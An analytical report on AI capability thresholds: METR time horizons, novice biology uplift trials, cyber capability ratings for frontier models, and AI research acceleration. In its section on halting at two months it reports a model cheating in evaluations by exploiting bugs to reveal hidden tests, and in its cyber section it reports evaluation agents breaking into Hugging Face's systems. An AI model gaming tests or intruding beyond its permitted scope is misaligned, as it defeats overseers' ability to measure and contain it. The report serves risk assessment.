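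METR released an extended set of tasks on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in their title that AI R&D-relevant model capabilities "are improving rapidly" and "are getting harder to ...". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in *The Information* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles every 3.6 months.

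The trend in time horizons is better established than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if METR's times were wrong by as much as individual workers typically differ from one another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. The horizons rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis included failed human attempts, which show that some tasks are harder than the times from successful attempts suggest. ErnestScribbler couldn't check whether METR had assigned stronger workers to the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

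### Predicting success on a 40-hour task

Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) gives GPT-6 Astra a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes. This is probably a mistake, because 12 hours is METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, a model seven months older, and it conflicts with the reported horizon of a working week. The two numbers can still be used for a hypothetical model.

The odds fall from 4 to 1 at 70 minutes to even at 720 minutes, so their logarithm falls by ln 4, or 1.386. The task length doubles log₂(720/70) = 3.36 times over that range. The slope is therefore

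β = 1.386 / 3.36 = 0.41

A 40-hour task is log₂(40/12) = 1.74 doublings longer than the model's 12-hour 50% horizon. With a slope of −0.41 per doubling, the log-odds of success are −0.41 × 1.74 = −0.72, or a 33% chance. If the horizon could be anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours, as with Opus 4.6, the same slope would give a chance between 23% and 57%.

The slope of the curve matters as much as the 50% horizon. A second model with the same 12-hour horizon but an 80% horizon of 4 hours would be more reliable than the first on short tasks but less capable on long ones, with only an 18% chance at the 40-hour task. The first model's curve also implies a 10% chance at tasks of about 480 hours, or twelve working weeks, and 99% reliability only on tasks shorter than 20 seconds. Neither of these last two figures can be taken literally, because the suite has no 480-hour tasks and METR doesn't try to estimate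 99% horizons.

A 33% success rate on 40-hour tasks could mean that the model succeeds on every task a third of the time, or that it always succeeds on a third of the tasks and never on the rest. METR finds a mix of the two. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the remainder. An attacker who keeps retrying one difficult target therefore gains less than if each attempt had an independent chance of success, but an attacker who doesn't care which hospital to break into can try many and get into the ones where the model works.

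### Whether human time measures difficulty

A time horizon is only meaningful if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by estimating each task's difficulty from which of 26 AI systems had solved it, then comparing that estimate with the time the task takes people. The two are strongly related over the whole suite but barely related for tasks of between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model that went from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one had therefore improved much less than a model that went from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the relationship will stay steady for tasks longer than those in the suite.

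Some work takes people a long time only because they read, type and remember slowly. METR excludes the most obvious cases. For example, it treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because separate workers could share them. This is sensible for measuring difficulty, but it leaves out the danger of doing short tasks at scale. Searching ten million lines of code for a weakness is also a short task done many times, and an attacker with thousands of copies of a model could finish it overnight.

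Other tasks are quick for people and hard for models. When METR tried its method on questions about videos, the time people needed was only weakly related to whether the AI succeeded. Nguyen and Fithian also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which found that human time predicted AI success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

A threshold set in human hours can't capture an AI system's ability on tasks that people can't do as well, however long they have. For example, people can't predict how a small molecule will fit a protein nearly as well as Isomorphic Labs' system does. An evaluator could substitute the time a team would need to find the answer by experiment, but that would measure laboratory work rather than prediction.

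People sometimes fail at tasks they can do, and METR's 50% threshold doesn't account for how often. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* instead uses the task length at which a model's success rate drops below that of people. The figure in the title is more than 800,000 years. If well-paid experts could do about twice as well as METR's experts on the longest tasks, this horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 would be 35.9 minutes. The calculation mostly shows how little anyone knows about human reliability on long tasks, although the estimated date of human-level performance moved only from early to late 2026.

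### How horizons vary with the work and the worker

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other kinds of task, including self-driving and operating a computer. METR found similar exponential growth across domains but very different horizon lengths, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. If the horizon in another domain were 100 times shorter than in software, a model with a 12-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of about 7 minutes in that domain. A reported time horizon is therefore incomplete without the type of work it applies to.

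Horizons also depend on how well the timed person knows the project. METR's contractors start with little or no context, like a new employee. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff to fix problems in code the staff maintained. A task that takes a contractor 12 hours might therefore take someone who knows the code between 40 minutes and two and a half hours. The appropriate time depends on the threat. METR's times are about right for a hacker breaking into an unfamiliar network, who also lacks context. They overstate how much of the work at an AI company a model could take over, because the researchers there know their own code well.

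Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. In November, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on tasks its employees had assigned than on METR's original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times those for real work inside OpenAI and 41 times those inside Google. These ratios are rough because Naam inferred the METR horizons from a general index of ability. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on Epoch's own work tasks.

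In its November release, METR tested some of the judgment that tidy tasks leave out by asking models to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the results useful, but the best recent models were "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier had been clearly below it.

### The proposal to halt at two months

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a 2026 blog post, proposes replacing OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement with a time horizon. Development would halt once a model's 50% horizon, as measured by an independent body, passed two months. According to the post, a good researcher working without AI needs about that long to write a paper that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, will accept. The post acknowledges that two months is somewhat arbitrary and may be too permissive, but says that having a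 definite number in advance matters more.

The post doesn't specify whether the two months are working or calendar months. Two months is about 350 hours of full-time work, or about 1,460 hours on the calendar. A time horizon that starts at 12 hours and doubles every three and a half months would reach 350 hours after 17 months and 1,460 hours after 24. The post's forecast of "roughly, hopefully, two years" fits calendar time, but METR counts hours of work. If the best models already have a 50% horizon of 40 hours and it doubles every 3.6 months, they will reach 350 hours in about eleven months, in autumn 2027.

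Because growth is fast, large errors in the horizon become modest errors in the date. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months. The choice between a contractor and someone who knows the code shifts the date by 8 to 15 months, and a 33-fold gap between tidy tasks and real work shifts it by 18 months. An error of four months may be tolerable for a policy meant to act before AI research speeds up sharply, but an error of 18 months probably isn't.

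Someone would also have to measure a two-month horizon. For example, having four people attempt each of twenty tasks of about 350 hours would take 28,000 hours of work, or $2.8 million at $100 an hour. AI companies could easily afford this, but they would need to start well before models reached that horizon, and the participants would have to work without AI for two months. Using experts' estimates of how long the tasks take would be cheaper, but the halt would then depend on guesses.

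Cheating is another problem. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software. For instance, Sol exploited bugs to reveal hidden tests and extracted source code that described the expected answer. Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts. Counting them as failures is right for measuring honest software work, but it leaves out a skill that matters for security. Independence would require METR to publish without approval from OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff, which it needed for its post on this evaluation.

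The halt could come too early or too late. Writing a NeurIPS paper requires choosing a worthwhile question, but METR's tasks don't, so a model could exceed a two-month horizon on METR's suite and still be a poor researcher. A company could also automate much of its research with models that have a one-week horizon, if its staff split projects into week-long pieces and checked the results. A long horizon is better evidence that a company should investigate further than that it should stop. Anthropic used human time this way when it treated tasks of two to eight hours as a preliminary check. Such a check can be strict because a false alarm leads only to more testing.

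### What human time adds to a benchmark score

Hours of expert work are easier to understand than a benchmark score of 70%, which means little to anyone who hasn't seen the questions. They also have no upper limit, provided that evaluators keep adding longer tasks, whereas benchmark scores can't exceed 100%. Hours also measure the skilled labor an attacker needs. If a planned attack on a water company would take a skilled professional 300 hours, a model that can do most of the work greatly reduces that labor, whatever its percentile among programmers.

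Measuring AI ability in human hours adds less information than it appears to. Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model also estimates each AI system's ability without expressing it in human time, and after rescaling, these estimates match METR's time horizons almost exactly. An index without human units would work about as well for ranking models or noticing that progress has sped up.

Many dangerous actions take little time. An engineer could disable a safety check in a training program in five minutes, so a model with a short time horizon could do it too if it had access and nobody was looking. A persuasive conversation can take only ten minutes. A longer horizon might help a model plan either act, but the model could carry it out without one.

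Human working time also leaves out the years a person spent learning to do the task. A virologist might need two minutes to see why a novice's culture keeps dying, and almost anyone could look up a train time in two minutes. METR's method would give both tasks the same length, although very few people can do the first.

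## Thresholds for biological and cyber harm compared with the evidence

Expertise in virology takes years to acquire, which helps protect people from biological attacks. Most of the companies' biological thresholds describe a model that weakens this protection, either by helping novices or by removing the need for a scarce specialist. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity instead describes attacks that a model carries out without human help. There is now enough evidence in both domains to check whether the thresholds are triggered too late, too early or at about the right time.

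### Tests on which models outscore virologists

The best-known biology test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and its collaborators released in 2025. Each question describes a laboratory problem and lists four to ten statements about it. A test taker gets credit only for picking out every true statement and no false ones. The 36 virologists who took it averaged 22.1%. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the experts on questions from their own specialties, according to a METR (2026) article by a researcher who helped run a later laboratory trial.

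The scoring rule makes the gap look wider than it is. If every question had five statements and errors were independent, someone who judged 74% of statements correctly would get 0.74⁵, or 22%, of the questions right. GPT-6 Astra's score of 55.8% would correspond to judging 89% of statements correctly. Astra is clearly better than the average virologist at these questions, but its score, which is two and a half times as high, overstates how much more it knows.

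OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results on four tests that the company uses for its High biological threshold, which concerns meaningful help to novices. On three of the tests, the score to beat is that of an expert at the 80th percentile. On the fourth, which covers tacit knowledge (know-how that people normally gain only by doing the work), it is the score that experts' most common answers would get.

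| Test | Mark to beat | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (VCT questions) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts Astra as above the mark on three of the four. The tacit knowledge result depends on how OpenAI scored refusals. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly, and OpenAI credited it with another 16 that it had declined to answer in full. This is a sensible upper bound, since a user might get around the refusals, but nobody knows whether Astra could have answered those 16.

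OpenAI therefore classifies Astra as High as a precaution, and says that laboratory studies may change the conclusion. It reasons that learning laboratory skills is a main bottleneck for novices, and that a model that troubleshoots like an expert might remove that bottleneck. The tests don't measure whether it does. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives another model's scores on the VCT, treats the test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

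When models scored below experts on these tests, developers could use the results to help rule out the danger. Models now outscore experts on most of the tests, so developers can no longer rule it out this way, but they haven't shown that models help novices do more in a laboratory.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use both the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone, without instructions, on five tasks that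 together model the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The people who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

The main measure was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a ratio of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with it and 55.3% without it, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data, and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

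These results surprised most forecasters. Subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. The trial is strong evidence against the predicted gain of 15 percentage points, since a rough calculation from the same counts puts the largest plausible gain at about 7 points. It is only weak evidence against the predicted 2.25-fold increase, which falls within the interval for the ratio. So few people in either group finished that a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

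Added expected harm depends on how many percentage points the success rate rises, not on the ratio, though even a small rise could matter if a single success could start a pandemic. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. The 2025 trial's results make a fivefold uplift unlikely for the models it used.

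### Why expert-level answers gave novices so little

Novices gained much more from AI when the work was on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems, including the VCT. One group of 10 people answered written questions over two months, and another 47 people did programming tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with an expert baseline, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. The ratio is large partly because accuracy without AI was so low. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary by thinkingaides, puts accuracy at 5% without AI and 17% with it.

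The models often did better alone than novices did using them. So even on written questions, people didn't get the full benefit of the model, because they asked the wrong thing or misread or overruled a good answer. OpenAI's threshold concerns what a person can do with a model, which the VCT score doesn't measure because it covers only the model's own performance.

Novices are also bad at noticing when a model is wrong. Suppose a procedure involves ten decisions and the model is right about each one 89% of the time. Someone who follows it blindly will get all ten right 31% of the time (0.89¹⁰), while someone with enough experience to catch half of the errors will get all ten right 57% of the time. A model with expert-level answers could therefore help a trained person more than the novice in the threshold. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices' trouble noticing errors is one explanation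 for their result, along with inexperience at using the models. About 40% of the participants with access to AI never uploaded a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

The models caused some of the failures. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how researchers from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. In the DNA task, the original analysis had counted 56 people with AI as choosing the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that 79% had failed at the practical work. But many of the 56 had requested several options and then used a wrong one. Only 29 began their last attempt with the right materials and method, so the success rate among people who could have succeeded was as high as 41% (12 of 29). The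 models had often given wrong advice on this choice, which people make entirely at a computer.

That makes lack of practical skill a weaker barrier than the trial first suggested. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and argues that the simplest routes to misuse require only basic laboratory skills. One result of the trial supports this claim, since more than half of the participants without AI learned to grow cells, which the trial's designers had expected to be hard without a teacher. But very few of them completed the whole sequence.

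Judgment may be a more lasting problem than missing facts. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of real laboratory projects up to a decision and asked what the next experiment should be. Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria (95% interval, 34% to 48%). The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge. Novices, unlike experienced scientists, usually couldn't supply such a hint.

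### What the trial cannot rule out for newer models

Most of the trial's data come from models now more than a year and a half old. Participants got GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes in the transcripts and handle badly written questions better. They expect a new trial might find a larger effect. That seems likely, but even with better advice on the computer-based steps, participants would still have to carry out the practical ones.

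The trial could also have mismeasured the effect of the models it did use. Participants couldn't study at home or ask anyone for help, and a determined attacker would have more than eight weeks to learn how to use AI well. However, participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain the materials themselves, so their success rates are weak evidence about a complete attack.

Laboratory automation could make the outcome depend less on a novice's skill. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on tasks that combine biology with software, and finds that the best ones match or exceed experts. In a test in a real laboratory, a model wrote and ran instructions for a robot, which successfully assembled DNA. The test covered one step under favourable conditions. If robots could do most of the practical work, though, developers would learn much less about the danger from a trial that measured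 people's skill at the bench.

The evidence is even thinner for thresholds about replacing a specialist. A trial would need teams of experts working on new problems. Such experts are hard to recruit, and METR points out that success at new research is harder to define than success at an established procedure. For its Critical biological threshold, which concerns experts and new threats, OpenAI instead asks the model to predict the results of real, mostly unpublished experiments. Astra fell short of the cutoff on all four tests. On one of them, its predictions had a correlation of 0.53 with the measurements, below the cutoff of 0.60. These tests have no human baseline, so OpenAI did not have to choose the right people for a comparison. But it still had to set the cutoffs, and it relied heavily on the judgment of its staff and outside experts, including a survey of 14 for the newest tests.

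### Whether the biological thresholds fired early

Claude Opus 4 is the clearest case for an early trigger. Anthropic put the model under stricter safeguards in May 2025, and Zhang and colleagues say one reason was the uplift in a trial about acquiring biological weapons. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the uplift as 2.53-fold for Opus 4 and 1.70-fold for the weaker Sonnet 4. Participants in that trial wrote plans and did no laboratory work. A month later, Hong and colleagues gave their participants Opus 4 and competing models, and found no significant gain in laboratory work.

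By that standard, Anthropic acted before the model could give a novice much practical help. OpenAI's rating of Astra is harder to judge, because nobody has published a comparable trial with a model that strong. Treating expert-level test scores as a sign that a model can give dangerous help may have been premature in 2025 but may be right now.

The test, not the human comparison in the threshold, caused the early trigger. The threshold is defined by what novices can do with a model's help, but the tests compare the model with experts, and a model can outscore an expert on a test long before it makes a novice competent.

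The same threshold could be reached too late. People with some training may gain more from AI than novices do, as Hong and colleagues' explanation implies, so AI could make them dangerous before a company has proof that it helps novices. Anthropic's wording partly covers this because it refers to people with a basic technical background. No published trial compares how much novices and trained biologists gain from AI in a real laboratory, so the size of this problem is unknown.

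A company can also have good reasons to act early. The METR piece notes that safeguards against biological misuse took months to develop, and recommends building them before a trial shows they are needed. The trial took four people more than a year of work, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Introducing safeguards early does some harm, mainly to biologists whose legitimate questions a model refuses, but that harm is small compared with a pandemic that safeguards came too late to prevent.

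### The cyber decisions of 2026

The cyber evidence arrived much faster:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and limits it to selected organisations |
| 11 June | Epoch AI reviews the public evidence about the model |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra |
| 1 September | OpenAI concludes that Astra meets the threshold |
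| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra with new safeguards and welcomes the public to "the AGI era" |

Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws. None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's current policy concerns cyberattacks, so the company seems to have judged this model individually. Participants in Anthropic's Project Glasswing programme used the model to secure their own software.

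Independent tests supported part of Anthropic's case. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. According to a summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, Mythos completed all 32 steps of one simulation in three out of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done, and averaged 22 steps. But the networks were small and weakly defended, and nobody was trying to stop the attack.

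Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Most of the benchmarks measure exploitation, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack.

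The evidence about finding flaws is less clear. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software, and raised four false alarms.

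Wiblin argues in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that society's response should depend on what a model can do and where the trend is heading, not on how far it outperforms other models. Distance from a trend is a poor basis for a safety decision because a model exactly on trend could still be the first one able to attack a power grid.

### How well Astra's results fit the Critical threshold

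OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that recent tests of Astra and expert assessments meant the company could no longer rule out the Critical level. OpenAI paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and settled the classification 25 days later. Astra's final ratings in the system card are Critical for cybersecurity, High for biology and chemistry, and below High for AI self-improvement.

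The most important tests involved a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. Experts supervised Astra for safety but weren't allowed to give it ideas or direct its research. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. The browser attack took 29 hours, but the experts then discovered that the version tested lacked some of the usual protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours.

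The outside results are more mixed. The security company Irregular tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, so two hardened products and a long list of less protected ones could reasonably be considered slightly short of it. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, so if the classification was wrong, it was probably a little early.

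However, because the threshold requires a model to work without human help, a model can become dangerous before reaching it. OpenAI notes that people normally guide AI agents in this kind of research by suggesting where to look and stopping them from pursuing dead ends. A skilled attacker could do the same with a model that can't yet finish the work alone. OpenAI's lower cyber threshold partly covers this danger, and in February the company had treated a model as having reached that level.

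A real intrusion also came before the Critical rating. During a cybersecurity evaluation, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra wasn't involved, and OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. A policy with only the Critical threshold would therefore have taken effect too late for this incident. The High threshold had already been reached, but its safeguards didn't contain the agents. OpenAI believes that the protections it used in its public products would have contained them.

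The human trials in cybersecurity resemble those in biology. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) asked 157 people to complete simulated attacks and gave a random half of them access to 2025 models. Most of the gains from AI were not statistically significant, and hardly anyone finished the harder attacks with or without it. On the easiest attack, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among people with technical skills. This is weak evidence against the idea that trained people always benefit more, at least on tasks they can do without help.

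The trial ended in January 2026. By September, Astra could break into a hardened browser on its own, so what it could do was no longer limited by a novice's ability to follow its advice. OpenAI's experts could watch it do this in a laboratory. In biology, evaluators mostly have to rely on tests of knowledge, because people still do much of the practical work and a full demonstration would be unacceptable.

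### What the order of events shows

Both companies acted on a specific danger before anyone had agreed that AGI existed. A policy that waited for OpenAI to announce AGI would have started almost five months after Anthropic restricted Mythos and 27 days after OpenAI warned about Astra. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus called the question of whether Mythos was AGI a red herring because AI can cause harm without being AGI, and he was correct as far as decisions on cyber safeguards are concerned.

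Whether Mythos came before AGI depends on the definition of AGI. Chen and his co-authors argued in *Nature* in February that existing models were already AGI, which would put AGI two months before Mythos. In October, Hassabis still expected AGI to take two to three years. The sequence shows that companies can recognise a dangerous capability without settling this dispute, but it can't show whether that capability or AGI arrived first.

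It also does not show that danger and general ability diverge. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes Mythos as a general-purpose language model, not a specialised hacking system. OpenAI described Astra at its release as the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed. In *Claude Mythos #3*, thezvi reports an estimate by Ramez Naam that put Mythos narrowly ahead of OpenAI's models on a general index, though another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, questioned the analysis. These events are roughly what we would expect if hacking ability simply rose with general ability, because the most general models would then be the first to set off a cyber alarm.

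Better evidence that danger can be separate from general capability would be a weak general model that was dangerous, or a very capable one that wasn't. Epoch AI mentions a possible example of the first, a claim by the security company AISLE that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos's abilities. But recognising a flaw is much easier than finding it in millions of lines of code and building an attack, so these models aren't nearly as dangerous as Mythos.

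A comparison between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol comes closer to the second. Astra was far better than Sol at unfamiliar games and solved two and a half times as many of Irregular's cyber challenges. SecureBio's biology results were mixed. Astra set a record on the VCT and was better at reproducing published biological AI models, but it scored 65.9% on a test about human pathogens, against Sol's 66.5%. On the experiment-prediction test where OpenAI's mark is 0.60, Astra scored 0.528 and Sol 0.529. Refusals and imperfect tests may hide some progress, and two models are far too few to establish a pattern. Still, raising all safeguards in step with general ability would have been right for Astra's hacking, but OpenAI's own tests gave it no reason to raise the biological rating to Critical as well.

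## Thresholds for replacing human AI researchers

The thresholds for biology and cybersecurity mostly describe harm that someone could do with a model, while those for AI research address a less direct danger. If a company's models take over much of the work of building their successors, new capabilities could arrive faster than anyone can test them, with fewer people overseeing the work. Anthropic and OpenAI each consider their highest research threshold met if a model matches or surpasses human researchers or if AI progress speeds up by a stated factor. A company can meet one condition without the other, and Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had done so.

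### Replacing researchers and speeding them up

Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI can do half of the work almost instantly. The project now takes 50 days, so the same staff can finish twice as many projects. If AI can do 90% of the work, the project takes 10 days and output rises tenfold. More generally, if AI does a share f of the work s times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

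Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law. In both examples s is very large, yet AI hasn't fully replaced any researcher. The researchers still do the part AI can't do, and research would stop if they all left.

A system could also replace human researchers without speeding up research. If it could do all of the work (f = 1) but no faster than people (s = 1), the speed-up would be 1. It could meet Anthropic's test of full substitution, but research would go no faster until the company ran more copies.

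The two events also bring different dangers. AISI's *Technical primer* warns that faster progress could outpace developers' ability to measure capabilities and test safeguards. This could happen before any researcher lost their job. The primer adds that as AI systems do more of the work, each generation has more influence on the next. Full replacement would remove the people best placed to notice that a model had tampered with its successor.

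Small changes in f matter much more when f is already high. With a very large s, raising f from 50% to 55% increases the speed-up from 2 to 2.2, while raising f from 90% to 95% doubles the speed-up from 10 to 20. A company that knew f only to within five percentage points could therefore badly misjudge how fast its research was about to become.

### Why ten times the output isn't ten times the progress

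The formula wrongly assumes that researchers keep doing the same tasks in the same proportions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported in June that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If coding had been half of their job and the mix of tasks had stayed the same, their code output could have at most doubled. They must have shifted towards work that AI speeds up, and some of the extra code probably has little value.

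Research also needs computing power for experiments, and AI progress depends on larger training runs as well as better algorithms. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, applies this to Anthropic's doubling test. In Anthropic's example, doubled progress is an 81-fold gain in a year. If computing power triples, as in a normal year, algorithms have to improve 27-fold instead of the usual threefold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. Cotra assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so the rate of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, and tripling that rate would take nine times the labour.

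The same assumptions give the following results for different values of f, with a very large s:

| Share of research work that AI does (f) | Speed-up of researchers' work | Speed-up of algorithmic progress | Speed-up of AI progress overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 10 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| 98.8% | 81 | 9 | 5 |

AI that did half of the research work would speed up progress by only about 20%. Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress, would be met when AI did roughly nine-tenths of the work, with human researchers still essential. OpenAI's threshold, a fivefold speedup, would require AI to do nearly all of it. On this model, OpenAI's threshold would give little warning before AI fully replaced human researchers, whereas Anthropic's could be met well before then.

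These numbers are rough, and Cotra thinks they understate the labour needed to keep up a faster pace. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work. Cotra guesses that doubled progress at Anthropic now implies a roughly tenfold speed-up of its researchers, as if each had ten days for every calendar day. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speed-up of about twelvefold. Such reports deserve some suspicion, because programmers in a 2025 METR trial believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

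The equal weighting of labour and computing power is also a guess. If computing power for experiments mattered far more than labour, no amount of AI assistance could double the pace of progress. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that the recent acceleration rules out the strongest versions of this view, though a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later. This argument holds only if AI caused the acceleration, which is disputed.

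### Whether a fivefold test comes too late

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, the blog post that proposed a two-month time horizon as a red line, argues that the fivefold test would apply too late. OpenAI requires the faster pace to last for "several months". If that means six months, the threshold would apply six months late, after 30 months' worth of ordinary progress. The post rounds this to about three years, and it assumes that the pace jumps straight to five times normal and stays there. Six months at double the pace would produce one year of ordinary progress, and Anthropic needn't wait that long because it can act on an expected rate.

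OpenAI's framework partly answers this, because its other test, a superhuman research scientist, is meant to give earlier warning, and the High threshold comes before both tests. The post argues that a model better than the best human researchers is hardly an early warning, and that the framework doesn't explain how to recognise such a model. Under the table's assumptions, the post is right that both tests come late.

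A higher factor has the advantage of being easier to detect. The post cites an Epoch AI estimate of the pace of algorithmic progress with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The geometric mean of those bounds is about 8 months, so the estimate could be off by a factor of about 1.8 in either direction. A doubling would barely exceed that uncertainty. A fivefold acceleration would far exceed it, although the post suggests that it might not.

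OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards, while meeting Anthropic's threshold doesn't by itself require a halt. A company can reasonably want stronger evidence to halt development than to tighten security. That is a reason to have a separate threshold, with lighter requirements, at a twofold speedup in AI progress, but OpenAI's framework has no speedup threshold below fivefold.

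The post also makes two complaints about enforcement. The first is that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card that had no outside evaluators. The second is that OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable system without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to acknowledge this publicly, stay more protective than the competitor and judge that overall risk doesn't meaningfully increase, but it would be making that judgment about itself.

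### The measured speed-up at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on the pace of progress is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff studied Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees. Their main public measure was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

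Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that recent internal models raised that estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Someone with access only to public models could have concluded that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

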